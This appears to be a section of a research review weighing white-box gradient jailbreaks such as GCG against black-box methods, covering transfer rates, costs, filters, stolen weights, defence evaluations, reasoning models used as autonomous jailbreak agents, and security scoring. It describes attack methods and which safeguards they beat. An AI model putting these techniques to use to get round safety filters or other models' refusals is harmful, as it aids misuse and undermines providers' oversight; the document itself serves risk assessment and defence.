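The clearest negative result on more recent models comes from Hofer and colleagues. They built GCG strings on Qwen3-4B to make an AI agent carry out unwanted actions, such as sending an email. They kept only task pairs where GCG had worked on Qwen3-4B, then tried the same strings on other models. On GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, fewer than 2 percent of attempts succeeded. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate was 1.9 percent for strings built for one task and 7.7 percent for strings built to work across tasks, which took about 22 hours each to build. This was prompt injection, so the figures may not carry over exactly to jailbreaks. However, a program checked whether the agent had carried out the action, so no judge could inflate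 the success rates.

Other attacks prepared on open-weight models have had more success against closed models. *JailBound* (2026) reports that prompts optimized on Qwen2.5-14B succeeded 32.9 percent of the time on average against GPT-5.1. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) uses an evolutionary search, without gradients, to find fake conversations that lead up to a harmful request. Of its 40 strongest attacks on GPT-OSS-120B, seven (17.5 percent) also worked on Claude Opus 4.7 and six on Claude Sonnet 4.6. With only 40 attacks, the 95 percent confidence interval for the Opus result runs from about 9 to 32 percent. GPT-OSS-120B, the model the attacks were evolved against, also judged whether they succeeded.

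| Attack | Prepared on | Target | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG suffixes, one try (*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*) | Not the target | Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.3% |
| GCG prompt injection (Hofer and colleagues) | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Below 2% |
| Optimized prompts (*JailBound*) | Qwen2.5-14B | GPT-5.1 | 32.9% |
| Evolved conversations (*ContextualJailbreak*) | GPT-OSS-120B | Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% |

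These tests differ in their requests, judges and number of tries, so the exact ranking means little. But the gap between the top and bottom halves of the table is large enough to take seriously. A GCG suffix from a small open-weight model is now a poor way to attack a leading closed model, while some other kinds of prompts prepared on an open-weight model still succeed fairly often.

### Why related models share weaknesses

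Zou and colleagues found that their suffixes transferred to other models, so at least some jailbreaks don't depend on an accident in one model's training. They suspected that the suffixes transferred because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's answers, as the suffixes worked best on GPT models.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, measured this kind of kinship directly. They gave 10,000 harmless prompts to 20 open-weight models and recorded the activations each prompt produced. For each prompt, they listed the 100 other prompts whose activations were closest. Two models are similar if they produce similar lists:

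similarity = entries on both models' lists ÷ entries on either model's list

If two models share 50 of the 100 neighbours for every prompt, each pair of lists contains 150 different entries, and the similarity is 50/150, or about 0.33.

They then ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on every model, collecting ten answers to each prompt. The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted whether it would work on the other. No highly similar pair had weak transfer in this sense, but some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer, so similarity seems sufficient but not necessary for strong transfer.

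A correlation like this could have many causes, so Angell and colleagues tried making models more alike. They trained a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" from a different family, using the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. In the largest pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means sharing about 59 neighbours out of 100 instead of 44. Jailbreaks that worked on the student then worked better on the teacher. New GCG suffixes built on the student also worked better on the teacher in all three pairs they tried.

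Collecting harmless answers looks like ordinary use, so a provider watching for harmful requests would see none until the attacker sent the finished attack. But all the teachers were open-weight models, so the experiment doesn't show that imitation works against a closed model with filters. Imitation also changes a student in many ways at once, and the gains in transfer didn't closely track the gains in similarity.

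Attacks may transfer more easily between models with similar activations, because refusal depends on those activations. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the best predictor of whether a suffix transfers is how far it pushes activations away from the refusal direction. A suffix that does this in one model is more likely to do it in another that represents the request similarly.

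Optimizing an attack too heavily against the surrogate can make it transfer less well to other models. When Zou and colleagues ran GCG for 500 steps, transfer improved during the first half of the run and then got worse, even though the loss kept falling, because the search had begun to exploit quirks of the source models. *JailBound* reports a similar result on GPT-5.1, where a set of prompts selected for sensitivity transferred at 40.3 percent, compared with 25.5 percent for a set selected for a high score on the surrogate. An automated search that selects suffixes only by their loss will therefore tend to keep one that transfers less well.

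Attacks often transfer better between models from the same developer, though Llama 2 shows that a shared developer isn't enough. Hofer and colleagues' GCG strings succeeded on larger Qwen3 models between 22 and 36 percent of the time. *New Wide-Net-Casting Jailbreak Attacks Risk Large Models* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text. It paired closed models with plausible open-weight relatives, from the same company where possible, and got better results than with random pairings. A company that releases a small open-weight version of its closed model may therefore be giving attackers a useful surrogate.

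### Filters that the search cannot see

A suffix search on a surrogate does not include the filters around the target. The message has to pass the input filter, get the model to comply, and produce an answer that passes the output filter. If these steps had hypothetical, independent success rates of 40, 13 and 40 percent, the attack would succeed about 2 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.13 × 0.4).

Limbach and colleagues measured the effect of adding a detector to Qwen2.5-7B. The detector reads both prompts and answers, and replaces harmful answers with a fixed refusal. It reduced the success rate of AmpleGCG, a generator trained on GCG suffixes, from 23 percent to zero, and that of IHO from 87 to 55 percent.

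Content filters don't stop every attack. Limbach and colleagues trained IHO on Qwen2.5-32B and then sent its prompts to GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial model whose provider runs an undisclosed content filter. With 128 tries per request, IHO succeeded on 92.5 percent of requests according to the automated judge, though human checks lowered this figure somewhat. The result shows that training an attack on an open-weight model can prepare it for use against a filtered service, although IHO isn't a white-box attack because it needs no gradients from either model. A white-box attacker can also target the filter itself if its weights are public, as Claudini did with GPT-OSS-Safeguard.

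Providers can also detect an attack and suspend the customer's account. OpenAI suspended the account of Limbach and colleagues during preliminary tests, even though it had given them a research grant for this kind of testing. The researchers did not test Anthropic's models for similar reasons. An attacker can open another account, but a method that needs hundreds of tries becomes less practical if the provider suspends each account after only a few.

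Hidden safeguards make research harder too. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) reports a preliminary success rate of 21 percent when transferring jailbreaks to proprietary models, but the rate varied considerably with the model's settings and the time of day. When an attack on such a service fails, researchers can't tell from the failure whether the model refused or a filter blocked the attack. Angell and colleagues nevertheless prefer external filters to further refusal training, because developers can inspect and upgrade a filter separately, and because imitating the model's harmless answers doesn't copy the filter.

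### Closed models with stolen weights

A thief who copies a closed model's weights is in much the same position as someone who downloads an open-weight model. The provider's filters, monitoring and account bans work only on the provider's servers. The copied weights still contain the refusal training, but the thief can remove it. The remaining obstacle is hardware, since the largest models need far more than a home computer.

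Automated jailbreaking adds little risk when a model's weights have been stolen. Anyone able to steal them from an AI company can probably also remove the model's safeguards with a short fine-tuning run, or find someone who can. Protecting the weights therefore matters much more than making the model resistant to adversarial suffixes.

The thief could instead use the stolen copy to prepare attacks on the provider's own service. This might make sense for someone who can't afford to run the model at scale, or who wants to hijack other people's AI agents. The surrogate would be identical to the target, so the attacker wouldn't face the usual uncertainty about transfer and would only have to get past the provider's filters and monitoring. Attackers already have this advantage against companies that run public models as a service. OpenAI warns that GPT-OSS follows the system message less reliably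 than o4-mini does when the system message conflicts with the user's instructions, so companies that run GPT-OSS may be less able to block jailbreaks by adding instructions to the system message.

A partial leak could also help an attacker. The attack in *One Leak Away* needs only the base model, and it optimizes prompts directly for transfer to models fine-tuned from it, rather than only for breaking the base model.

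Fine-tuning one copy of a model might stop suffixes from transferring between copies, though. In *Snare*, suffixes found on a base model almost never worked on a version with added LoRA training, or vice versa. That training appears to have been the paper's own defence against suffix searches, so ordinary fine-tuning could protect much less. If a company retrained its hosted model after a theft, suffixes the thief had already prepared might stop working on it, but the stolen copy would work as well as before.

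### How far open models trail closed ones

White-box attacks work most reliably on open-weight models, which are usually not the most capable. If a model can provide no more information about a weapon than a library book, removing its refusals gives the user little more than the book would. Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the harmful answers that GCG got from GPT-OSS-20B. The answers scored high for severity but fairly low for novelty, meaning they mostly described familiar methods. The sample was small and the judge was automated, but the result illustrates how an attack can count as a success and still provide very little new information.

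This becomes less reassuring as open models improve. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated from two models that the gap on cyber tasks was four to seven months.

Suppose a company releases a closed model in January that can do some dangerous task no earlier model could do, and its safeguards hold perfectly. On these estimates, an open-weight model with similar abilities would appear between May and August. Anyone could then download it and remove its refusals, so whether suffixes transfer to the closed model would no longer matter for that task. The closed model's safeguards would have delayed misuse by several months, giving defenders time to fix vulnerable software, for example.

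The estimates could be wrong for any particular danger. A four-month gap in general ability doesn't guarantee a four-month gap in biology, and two models are weak evidence of a trend in cyber skills. Developers might also decide not to release weights once their models reach a certain level.

Jailbreaks made models' answers worse in 2024 tests by Souly and colleagues, but defenders can't count on that either. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models using five sets of biology questions. The more capable the model, the less performance it lost. Claude Opus 4.6, given the most time to think, lost almost nothing under nearly all the attacks. Losses tended to persist on tasks that need extensive reasoning, and looked substantial in a preliminary test where the model worked as an agent. These jailbreaks changed the prompt, not the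 weights, and Claude's weights are not public. But if open-weight models follow the same pattern, the stronger ones will be more useful to an attacker and less impaired by the jailbreak.

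## Would an attacker choose a white-box method?

An attacker who has the weights of the model they want to misuse can remove its refusals directly, or download a copy that someone else has altered. A gradient search is more likely to appeal to someone who can't alter their target, such as a hosted chatbot or another person's AI agent. That attacker has several other options, most of which require only an account.

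| Method | Access needed | What the attacker supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search, such as GCG | Weights of the target or of a similar model | A suitable GPU, working code and a correct set-up |
| Prompt templates | An account | Wording that somebody has already published |
| A second model that writes the attack | An account, plus an attacker model | Instructions for the attacker model |
| Trial and error by hand | An account | Ideas and patience |

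### What each attack costs to run

In 2023, attackers already had a much cheaper option than GCG. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023) describes PAIR, in which one language model writes a jailbreak and revises it based on the target's answer. Against Vicuna, each successful PAIR jailbreak took 34 seconds and cost about 3 cents. GCG took 1.8 hours on an Nvidia A100 and used 72 gigabytes of GPU memory. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost $3.60, more than 100 times as much.

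Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) made a more careful comparison in *Risk Under Pressure* by counting every operation, including those of the attacker model and the judge. They ran GCG, PAIR and a set of eight prompt templates against three sizes of the same model. The table shows the average number of operations per request, in trillions, that each attack had used by the time it had succeeded on half of the requests.

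| Target | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |

GCG used about 2.4 times as much computation as the templates on the smallest model and about 18 times as much on the largest. Three sizes from one family are weak evidence for a trend, but the trend is easy to explain, because GCG tests 128 candidate suffixes on the target at every step and each test takes more computation on a larger model.

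GCG also succeeded less often. After ten steps on Qwen2.5-7B, its attack success rate (ASR) was 73 percent, compared with 97 percent for PAIR and 94 percent for the templates. Ten steps is far below GCG's default of 500. Each step also gave the model another chance to comply, so the suffix may not have caused some of the successes.

In the study, however, extra safety training on Qwen3-4B lowered PAIR's attack success rate from 98 to 75 percent but raised GCG's from 36 to 67 percent. A developer who trains mostly against ordinary-looking prompts might therefore leave a model more vulnerable to gradient search. Even after the extra training, GCG succeeded slightly less often than either alternative.

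An attacker could also repeat the request. According to *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), one GCG step on Llama 3.1 8B takes 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations, while writing one 256-token answer takes 3.8 × 10¹². A single step therefore takes as much computation as about 87 answers, and a full run of 500 steps as much as about 43,000. Repetition doesn't work on a request the model always refuses, but Nguyen and colleagues found that 100 plain attempts worked better than one GCG response on Llama 2.

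These differences amount to little money, even though the ratios are large. The GCG runs by Ehghaghi and colleagues took 3 to 10 GPU-hours for 200 requests, which is 3 to 10 cents per request at $2 an hour. That cost would deter hardly any serious attackers. Access and reliability probably matter more to the choice of method.

### Gradient search against twelve defences

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, asked how well published defences hold up when attackers adapt to them. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and they had four ways to attack:

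- Gradient search.
- Reinforcement learning, in which a language model proposes attacks, receives a score for each and has its own weights updated to propose better ones.
- Evolutionary search, in which a language model rewrites the most promising attacks over many generations.
- An online competition with more than 500 human participants.

The researchers tested each defence with the automated attack they thought most likely to work. They assumed the attacker had plenty of computing power, and they checked the successful attacks by hand.

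| Defence | How it works | Attack | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Marks or repeats the user's task | Evolutionary search | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimized protective prompt | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| RPO | Adds an optimized protective prompt | Gradient search | 96% |
| Circuit breakers | Trains the model against harmful output | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
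| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore planted orders | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore planted orders | Evolutionary search | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Puts a separate detector around the model | Evolutionary search | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Puts a separate detector around the model | Evolutionary search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests the input with a hidden instruction | Reinforcement learning | Above 80% |
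| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | Evolutionary search | 76% |

(The figure for Data Sentinel is the model's accuracy on the task the attacker wanted done, which was about as high as with no defence. MELON's 76 percent rose to 95 when the attacker knew how it worked.)

Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. For instance, a fixed list of old attacks worked as little as 1 percent of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching.

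Gradient search appears only once in the main results, where it did almost as well as reinforcement learning, so it can be a strong attack. But Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks "still unreliable" and generally recommend methods that work directly with text. They had full access to most of these systems and the skill to use it, yet they mostly chose other methods, which is better evidence of what an expert attacker would choose than any table of costs.

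Their advice dates from October 2025, before Claudini's gradient-based programs defeated a 70-billion-parameter version of SecAlign in every trial of a simpler test. It also rests mostly on evidence about prompt injection, since only RPO and circuit breakers are mainly defences against jailbreaks.

The human competitors found a way past every defence they faced. On a selected subset of the scenarios, evolutionary search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the humans collectively succeeded every time. A scenario counted as broken if any one of several hundred people broke it, so one person working alone would probably do worse, perhaps much worse. The automated attacks also relied on experts, who chose a method for each defence and tuned it.

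### Giving the job to a reasoning model

A reasoning model, which works through a problem in private notes before it answers, can plan a conversation and adjust when the target model refuses. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, instructed four such models to jailbreak nine other models. In each conversation, the attacker received one of 70 harmful goals, opened with a greeting and had ten turns to achieve the goal. Nobody intervened after the conversation started.

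Three language models scored every answer from 0 to 5. Only a 5 counted as a success, meaning the answer gave detailed instructions a layperson could follow. The researchers scored 100 answers themselves, and their ratings closely matched the models'.

The headline success rate of 97.14 percent means that 68 of the 70 requests got a top score with at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target. Counting the best of 36 attempts makes the attack look much stronger than any single pairing was, the same problem that Chouldechova and colleagues criticized in a 392-attempt comparison.

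An attacker usually has one particular model in mind, so the results for each target are more useful. Together, the four attackers got top scores on 90 percent of requests against DeepSeek-V3, 61 percent against GPT-4o, 34 percent against o4-mini and only 3 percent (two requests) against Claude 4 Sonnet. The choice of attacker also made a big difference. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 90 percent of the requests against at least one target, while Qwen3 235B succeeded on 13 percent, largely because it kept including its plans in its messages to the target.

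Two control experiments support the claim that the reasoning models caused the successes. In the first, plain requests led to answers with a top score no more than about 4 percent of the time on any target. In the second, DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason before answering, played the attacker with the same instructions on a subset of the requests, and 4 of 900 answers got a top score.

Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that jailbreaking is now cheap and open to non-experts, but in their own tests a brief instruction to jailbreak the target didn't work. The instructions that did work came out of extensive testing and included advice on persuasion and on handling refusals. The researchers withheld them from publication, so a newcomer would have to write their own, which is still far easier than debugging a gradient attack. Defending against the attack may also be easy. When the researchers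 added a fixed safety reminder to every incoming message, only 5 of 900 attempts by DeepSeek-R1 got a top score. However, they tried this on just ten requests, and the attacker's instructions didn't take the reminder into account.

Agents can also write black-box attack programs, much as Claudini's agents wrote gradient-based ones. *Evolve the Method, Not the Prompts* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes EvoSynth, a system in which one agent studies the target and picks an idea, a second writes code that turns a harmful request into an attack, and a third runs the conversation. If the attack fails, the system can rewrite the code. EvoSynth reached an ASR of 85.5 percent on Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 27.5 percent for one earlier multi-turn method, and averaged 95.9 percent over seven models.

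EvoSynth was allowed at most 180 messages to the target per request. GCG with its original settings tests 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, a total of 256,000, to find a 20-token suffix. The requests in the EvoSynth test covered misinformation and harassment as well as weapons, so its 85.5 percent success rate may be a poor guide to how well it works in the areas that providers guard most closely.

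The attacker model can be small. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey with later additions, describes attacker models with only about a billion parameters that were trained with reinforcement learning to jailbreak much bigger models. An ordinary home computer can run a model of that size.

### The price of a jailbreak that works again and again

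A criminal with many questions would prefer a universal jailbreak, one technique that works on most requests in a domain. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, tried to estimate the cost of finding one. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, such as role-play framings and text encodings, and wrote software to combine them. In July 2026 they tested four leading closed models with 1,000 random combinations and 500 designed by an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to test them).

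A combination counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75 percent of the 72 requests in one domain. The domains were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 expert | Average cost per jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) | $278 |
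| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |

The last two costs are statistical lower limits. Finding no successes in 1,000 random attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3 percent, and a search would cost $14,200 if the rate were about that high. If no combination of these blocks works, the attacker could spend any amount and get nothing.

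The $58 is an average: the total bill for the random search on Grok divided by the 63 jailbreaks it found. An attacker needs only one jailbreak and would stop there, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of finding the first. Roughly, it is

cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried.

Suppose an attempt costs 2 cents and 1 candidate in 50 is universal. An attacker who tests every candidate on 103 requests, the number needed to be confident that it works, would spend 103 × $0.02 × 50 = $103. A more careful attacker first tries each candidate on 8 requests and drops the failures. If one in ten passes, the average falls to 17.5 attempts per candidate and the total cost to $17.50. The full estimate rises if many of the successes are near-copies, because an attacker who misses the idea they share misses all of them.

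On this basis, the first jailbreak costs between $102 and $206 on Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and between $307 and $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The exception is biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak on any of the four models. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is therefore misleading in presenting $58 as enough to get harmful information out of Grok in every domain. It also gives a price of $24 for cyber, Grok's weakest domain. By the estimate above, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains where the search succeeded on Grok, at $206, perhaps because many of the successes were variations on a few ideas. The dollar figures depend on the method, but the models ranked in the same order under every setting Timm and colleagues tried.

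The findings of zero successes against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol look reliable for this kind of attack. FAR.AI's automated judge missed about 24 percent of real successes, but when people read 200 responses from the older Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, they found no successes. The result covers only fixed combinations. Timm and colleagues left out every attack that learns from the target's responses or internals, including GCG, because running such searches across the whole test would have cost too much. They also didn't check whether the answers were correct.

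So we can't tell from the leaderboard whether a gradient attack would have beaten the two strongest models. For the other models, it does show the alternatives a gradient attack has to compete with. By the rough estimate in the section on Claudini, each suffix that got a request past a safety filter cost about $2, and each new request needed a new suffix. After a few dozen requests, a universal jailbreak at $58 would be cheaper, and it gets an answer from the whole system instead of just passing a filter.

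### How much did the expert add?

The red-teamer's combinations were universal about 12 times as often as random ones on Grok and about 26 times as often on Gemini, so expertise evidently still matters. But what the red-teamer did sounds quite easy to automate.

The red-teamer mostly used a small set of blocks with a good record and left out those that seemed unlikely to help. Timm and colleagues could measure each block's value from the random search alone, by comparing combinations with and without it. The blocks the red-teamer favoured all raised the success rate, and the ones the red-teamer avoided made no difference or lowered it. A simple program could use the same results to drop the blocks that didn't help and run a second, better search, though nobody has shown that it would match the red-teamer.

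The expert's attacks also tended to succeed most on the same models and domains as the random ones. Across the ten model-domain pairings for Grok and Gemini, the two sets of success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93. Timm and colleagues take this to mean that expertise made attacks on known weak points more effective but did not uncover new ones. Against the two strongest models, 500 expert attacks did no better than 1,000 random ones.

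The random search also relied on a good deal of expertise. FAR.AI's researchers chose the blocks, rewrote most of them in a general form and added a few of their own, because providers tend to patch the exact prompts that circulate online. The announcement points out that anyone could find some of the ingredients with about fifteen minutes of searching, but finding them is a small part of building the toolkit. *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast with FAR.AI's chief executive Adam Gleave, makes clear that the prices are for API credits, the fees for using the target models, so they leave out this labour.

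The comparison's other weakness is that it involved only one red-teamer. A different person might have done much better or worse, and this red-teamer had to spread the 500 attacks evenly over 23 basic strategies instead of concentrating on the best ones.

### When a gradient search would be worth the trouble

A few situations do favour white-box search, including prompt injection. The attacker often gets one attempt and no reply, so they cannot persuade the model over ten turns. If the targeted AI agent runs on an open-weight model, the attacker can first refine the text on a downloaded copy.

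Another is an attack on a publicly available safety filter, where Claudini's agents did clearly better than earlier automated methods. An attacker can't use a long conversation to persuade a filter that only returns a label, though evolutionary search also worked well on the detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested.

An attacker might also care about secrecy. EvoSynth sends all 180 messages per request to the provider, which may suspend the account. GCG's 256,000 tests can run on the attacker's own hardware, so the provider sees only the finished prompt. This would be a strong reason to choose GCG if its suffixes transferred well to recent closed models, but they mostly don't.

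An attacker with the money for a long search against one of the best-defended models would probably choose a black-box method. Timm and colleagues expect searches that adapt to the target to work best where fixed prompts fail, and several such searches, including Boundary Point Jailbreaking, are black-box. They don't need the model's weights, which are secret for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

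Security researchers were sceptical of gradient attacks before GCG existed. Apruzzese and colleagues titled a paper *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They worked with people in industry and could not identify anyone who had computed gradients to carry out a real attack, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023).

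*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the argument to software that detects network intrusions. An outsider has no access to such a detector's gradients and can't easily query it. Simple changes made without knowledge of the model are much easier and often good enough. An attacker could even keep the structure of GCG without using the gradient. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who makes random changes, keeps the best one and repeats.

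Only part of this argument carries over to language models. People were already making it in June 2023, a month before GCG appeared. Anyone can now download a capable model and compute its gradients, so lack of access is no longer a general obstacle. But the claim that attackers use the easiest method that works seems stronger than before. A criminal who can jailbreak Grok by combining known tricks has no reason to rent a GPU for a white-box attack.

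Evidence about actual criminals is harder to find. Timm and colleagues list cases in which lone attackers used AI models to plan shootings and bombings, a terrorist group used them in combat and daily operations, and states used them for cyberattacks. These cases don't establish which jailbreaks were used, or whether any were needed, since a model may answer a question that looks innocent on its own.

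One reply to the sceptics is that agents have removed the skill barrier, since an attacker could ask an agent to run Claudini's published code without ever computing a gradient. This is a fair point about what is possible, but it says less about what attackers will choose, because agents have made the alternatives easier too. Chen and colleagues also published the code for EvoSynth, which works through an ordinary account on models whose weights nobody outside the company has. If every method becomes cheap and simple, attackers will choose by success rate, which currently favours black-box attacks on closed models.

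We also might not know if attackers were using white-box methods. Someone who jailbreaks a downloaded model at home sends nothing to any company, so no provider can detect or report it. The lack of known cases is therefore very weak evidence about private use of open-weight models, although many of those users would probably alter the weights instead of using a suffix.

It is somewhat better evidence about transfer attacks, because the finished prompt must pass through the provider's servers. If criminals often pasted GCG's gibberish into commercial chatbots, providers would have a good chance of noticing. Readable suffixes would be much harder to recognize, since the text alone may not reveal whether a person, a language model or a gradient search wrote it.

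## How do general security scores rate white-box jailbreaks against other attacks?

People who jailbreak a downloaded model leave no trace, so a developer can't judge the urgency of white-box attacks by counting real cases. Software companies have a similar problem with flaws that nobody has exploited yet, and they use standard scoring systems to decide which to fix first. In December 2024, Mansour Bahar and Wazan applied four of these systems to 56 attacks on language models. White-box jailbreaks scored higher than black-box ones on one system and lower on two, and were rated equally urgent on the fourth.

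### What an analyst decides under each system

DREAD, which Microsoft developed, is the simplest of these scores. The analyst rates an attack from 1 to 10 on damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, then averages the five ratings. GCG's ratings were 8, 9, 8, 8 and 6, for a score of 7.8. Scores of 7 or more count as high, and those from 4 up to 7 as medium.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the industry standard, and comes from FIRST, an association of security response teams. Under version 3.1, the analyst makes eight choices from fixed lists. Five concern how the attack works:

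- where the attacker can be, from anywhere on the network to physically at the machine;
- whether the attack is complex;
- what privileges the attacker needs on the system;
- whether another person has to do something, such as open a file;
- whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component, which CVSS calls a change of scope.

The other three concern harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability. A formula turns the choices into a score from 0 to 10, and a score of 9 or higher is rated critical.

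The OWASP Risk Rating comes from a project on the security of web applications. In the version Mansour Bahar and Wazan used, the analyst gives 15 marks. Eight concern likelihood, such as the attacker's motivation and the ease of discovery, and seven concern impact, including financial loss and damage to reputation. The score is likelihood multiplied by impact, while a separate grid sets the category, from "note" to "critical". (The published scores are about a tenth of what the formula gives, which puts them on a scale up to 10.)

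Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) uses a decision tree that leads the analyst to one of four decisions instead of a numerical score: defer, scheduled, out-of-cycle or immediate. Mansour Bahar and Wazan used the tree for suppliers, treating the model's developer as the supplier. This tree covers whether an exploit exists, whether attackers can automate the attack, how valuable each target is, how much control the attacker gains, and whether the public could be harmed.

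Of the four scores, only SSVC includes a question about automation, and none includes a question about whether the attacker needs the model's weights. The CVSS question about privileges comes closest, but the study rated GCG "none" on it.

### Fifty-six attacks, scored by three language models

Mansour Bahar and Wazan chose eight attacks from each of seven families. The families included jailbreaks, prompt injection, evasion (small changes to a text that make a model misclassify it), model extraction (recovering a model's training data or copying its abilities), model inference (finding out whether particular data was in the training set) and poisoning (tampering with training so that the model misbehaves later).

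The researchers estimated that human experts might need months or years to score everything, so they used GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Perplexity AI instead. They averaged the three models' answers to each question, rounded the result, and questioned the models when their reasoning looked wrong.

The averages below are arithmetic from the individual scores they published.

| Attack family | DREAD | CVSS | OWASP | SSVC: automatable | SSVC: immediate |
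|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box jailbreak | 6.8 | 7.7 | 2.8 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Black-box jailbreak | 7.2 | 7.0 | 3.4 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Prompt injection | 7.1 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Evasion | 7.0 | 6.9 | 2.8 | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Model extraction | 7.0 | 7.5 | 3.6 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Model inference | 6.8 | 8.2 | 3.7 | 7 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Poisoning | 7.2 | 7.2 | 4.2 | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

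White-box jailbreaks have the second-highest average on CVSS but are near the bottom on DREAD and OWASP. Model inference has the highest average on CVSS and one of the two lowest on DREAD. A company that fixed the highest-scoring attack family first would therefore start with a different family depending on which scoring system it used.

The attack families' average scores are also too close together for their order to mean much. On DREAD, the seven averages span about half a point, while the scores for individual white-box jailbreaks range from 5.8 to 7.8.

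CVSS rates model inference above model extraction, although Mansour Bahar and Wazan consider extraction slightly more harmful because recovering someone's data is worse than learning that a model trained on it. Every attack in both families got the top confidentiality rating, "high", so this difference in harm didn't affect the scores. Inference attacks were more often easy to carry out, which raised their scores.

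The table seems at odds with the statement that white-box jailbreaks "can be automated and highly rewarding." Nine of the 56 attacks got a "no" for automation, and four of those were white-box jailbreaks. By the study's count, white-box jailbreaks were the least automatable of the seven attack families.

### One model's answers about scope

White-box jailbreaks score higher than black-box ones on CVSS only because of how the models rated one item, whether the scope changed. Llama's rating was "changed" for all 16 jailbreaks and Perplexity's was "unchanged" for all 16, so GPT-4o's rating decided each result. That rating was "changed" for all eight white-box jailbreaks but for only two of the black-box ones.

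If GPT-4o had also assigned "changed" to the other six, the black-box average would have been about 7.7, the same as the white-box average. White-box attacks more often got "high" for both integrity, which raises the score, and complexity, which lowers it, and these effects roughly cancel out.

It's hard to see why scope should differ between the attack families. A GCG suffix and a role-play prompt both make a model write something it should have refused, and any further effect depends on who reads the answer.

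The models were no more consistent about what a jailbreak damages. In their OWASP scores, black-box jailbreaks averaged 8.0 for confidentiality and 1.6 for integrity, while white-box jailbreaks averaged 4.6 and 6.6. Yet on CVSS, the models gave three of the same black-box attacks the top rating for integrity. Most jailbreaks steal no records, alter no files and shut nothing down, although one black-box attack extracts personal information that a chatbot memorized, which is clearly a breach of confidentiality. Mansour Bahar and Wazan similarly say that existing systems put too much emphasis on confidentiality, integrity and availability.

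### How a view about complexity moves GCG from 7.5 to 9.3

CVSS 3.1 assigns a number to each choice. In the study, GCG is an attack over the network (0.85), with high complexity (0.44), no privileges (0.85) and nothing for another person to do (0.85). Multiplying these gives its exploitability:

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 2.22

GCG got "low" for confidentiality (0.22), "high" for integrity (0.56) and "none" for availability (0). The formula first combines the three:

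I = 1 − (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0) = 0.657

Because the scope changed, the impact is then

Impact = 7.52 × (I − 0.029) − 3.25 × (I − 0.02)¹⁵ = 4.72

and the score is

1.08 × (4.72 + 2.22) = 7.49,

which CVSS rounds up to 7.5.

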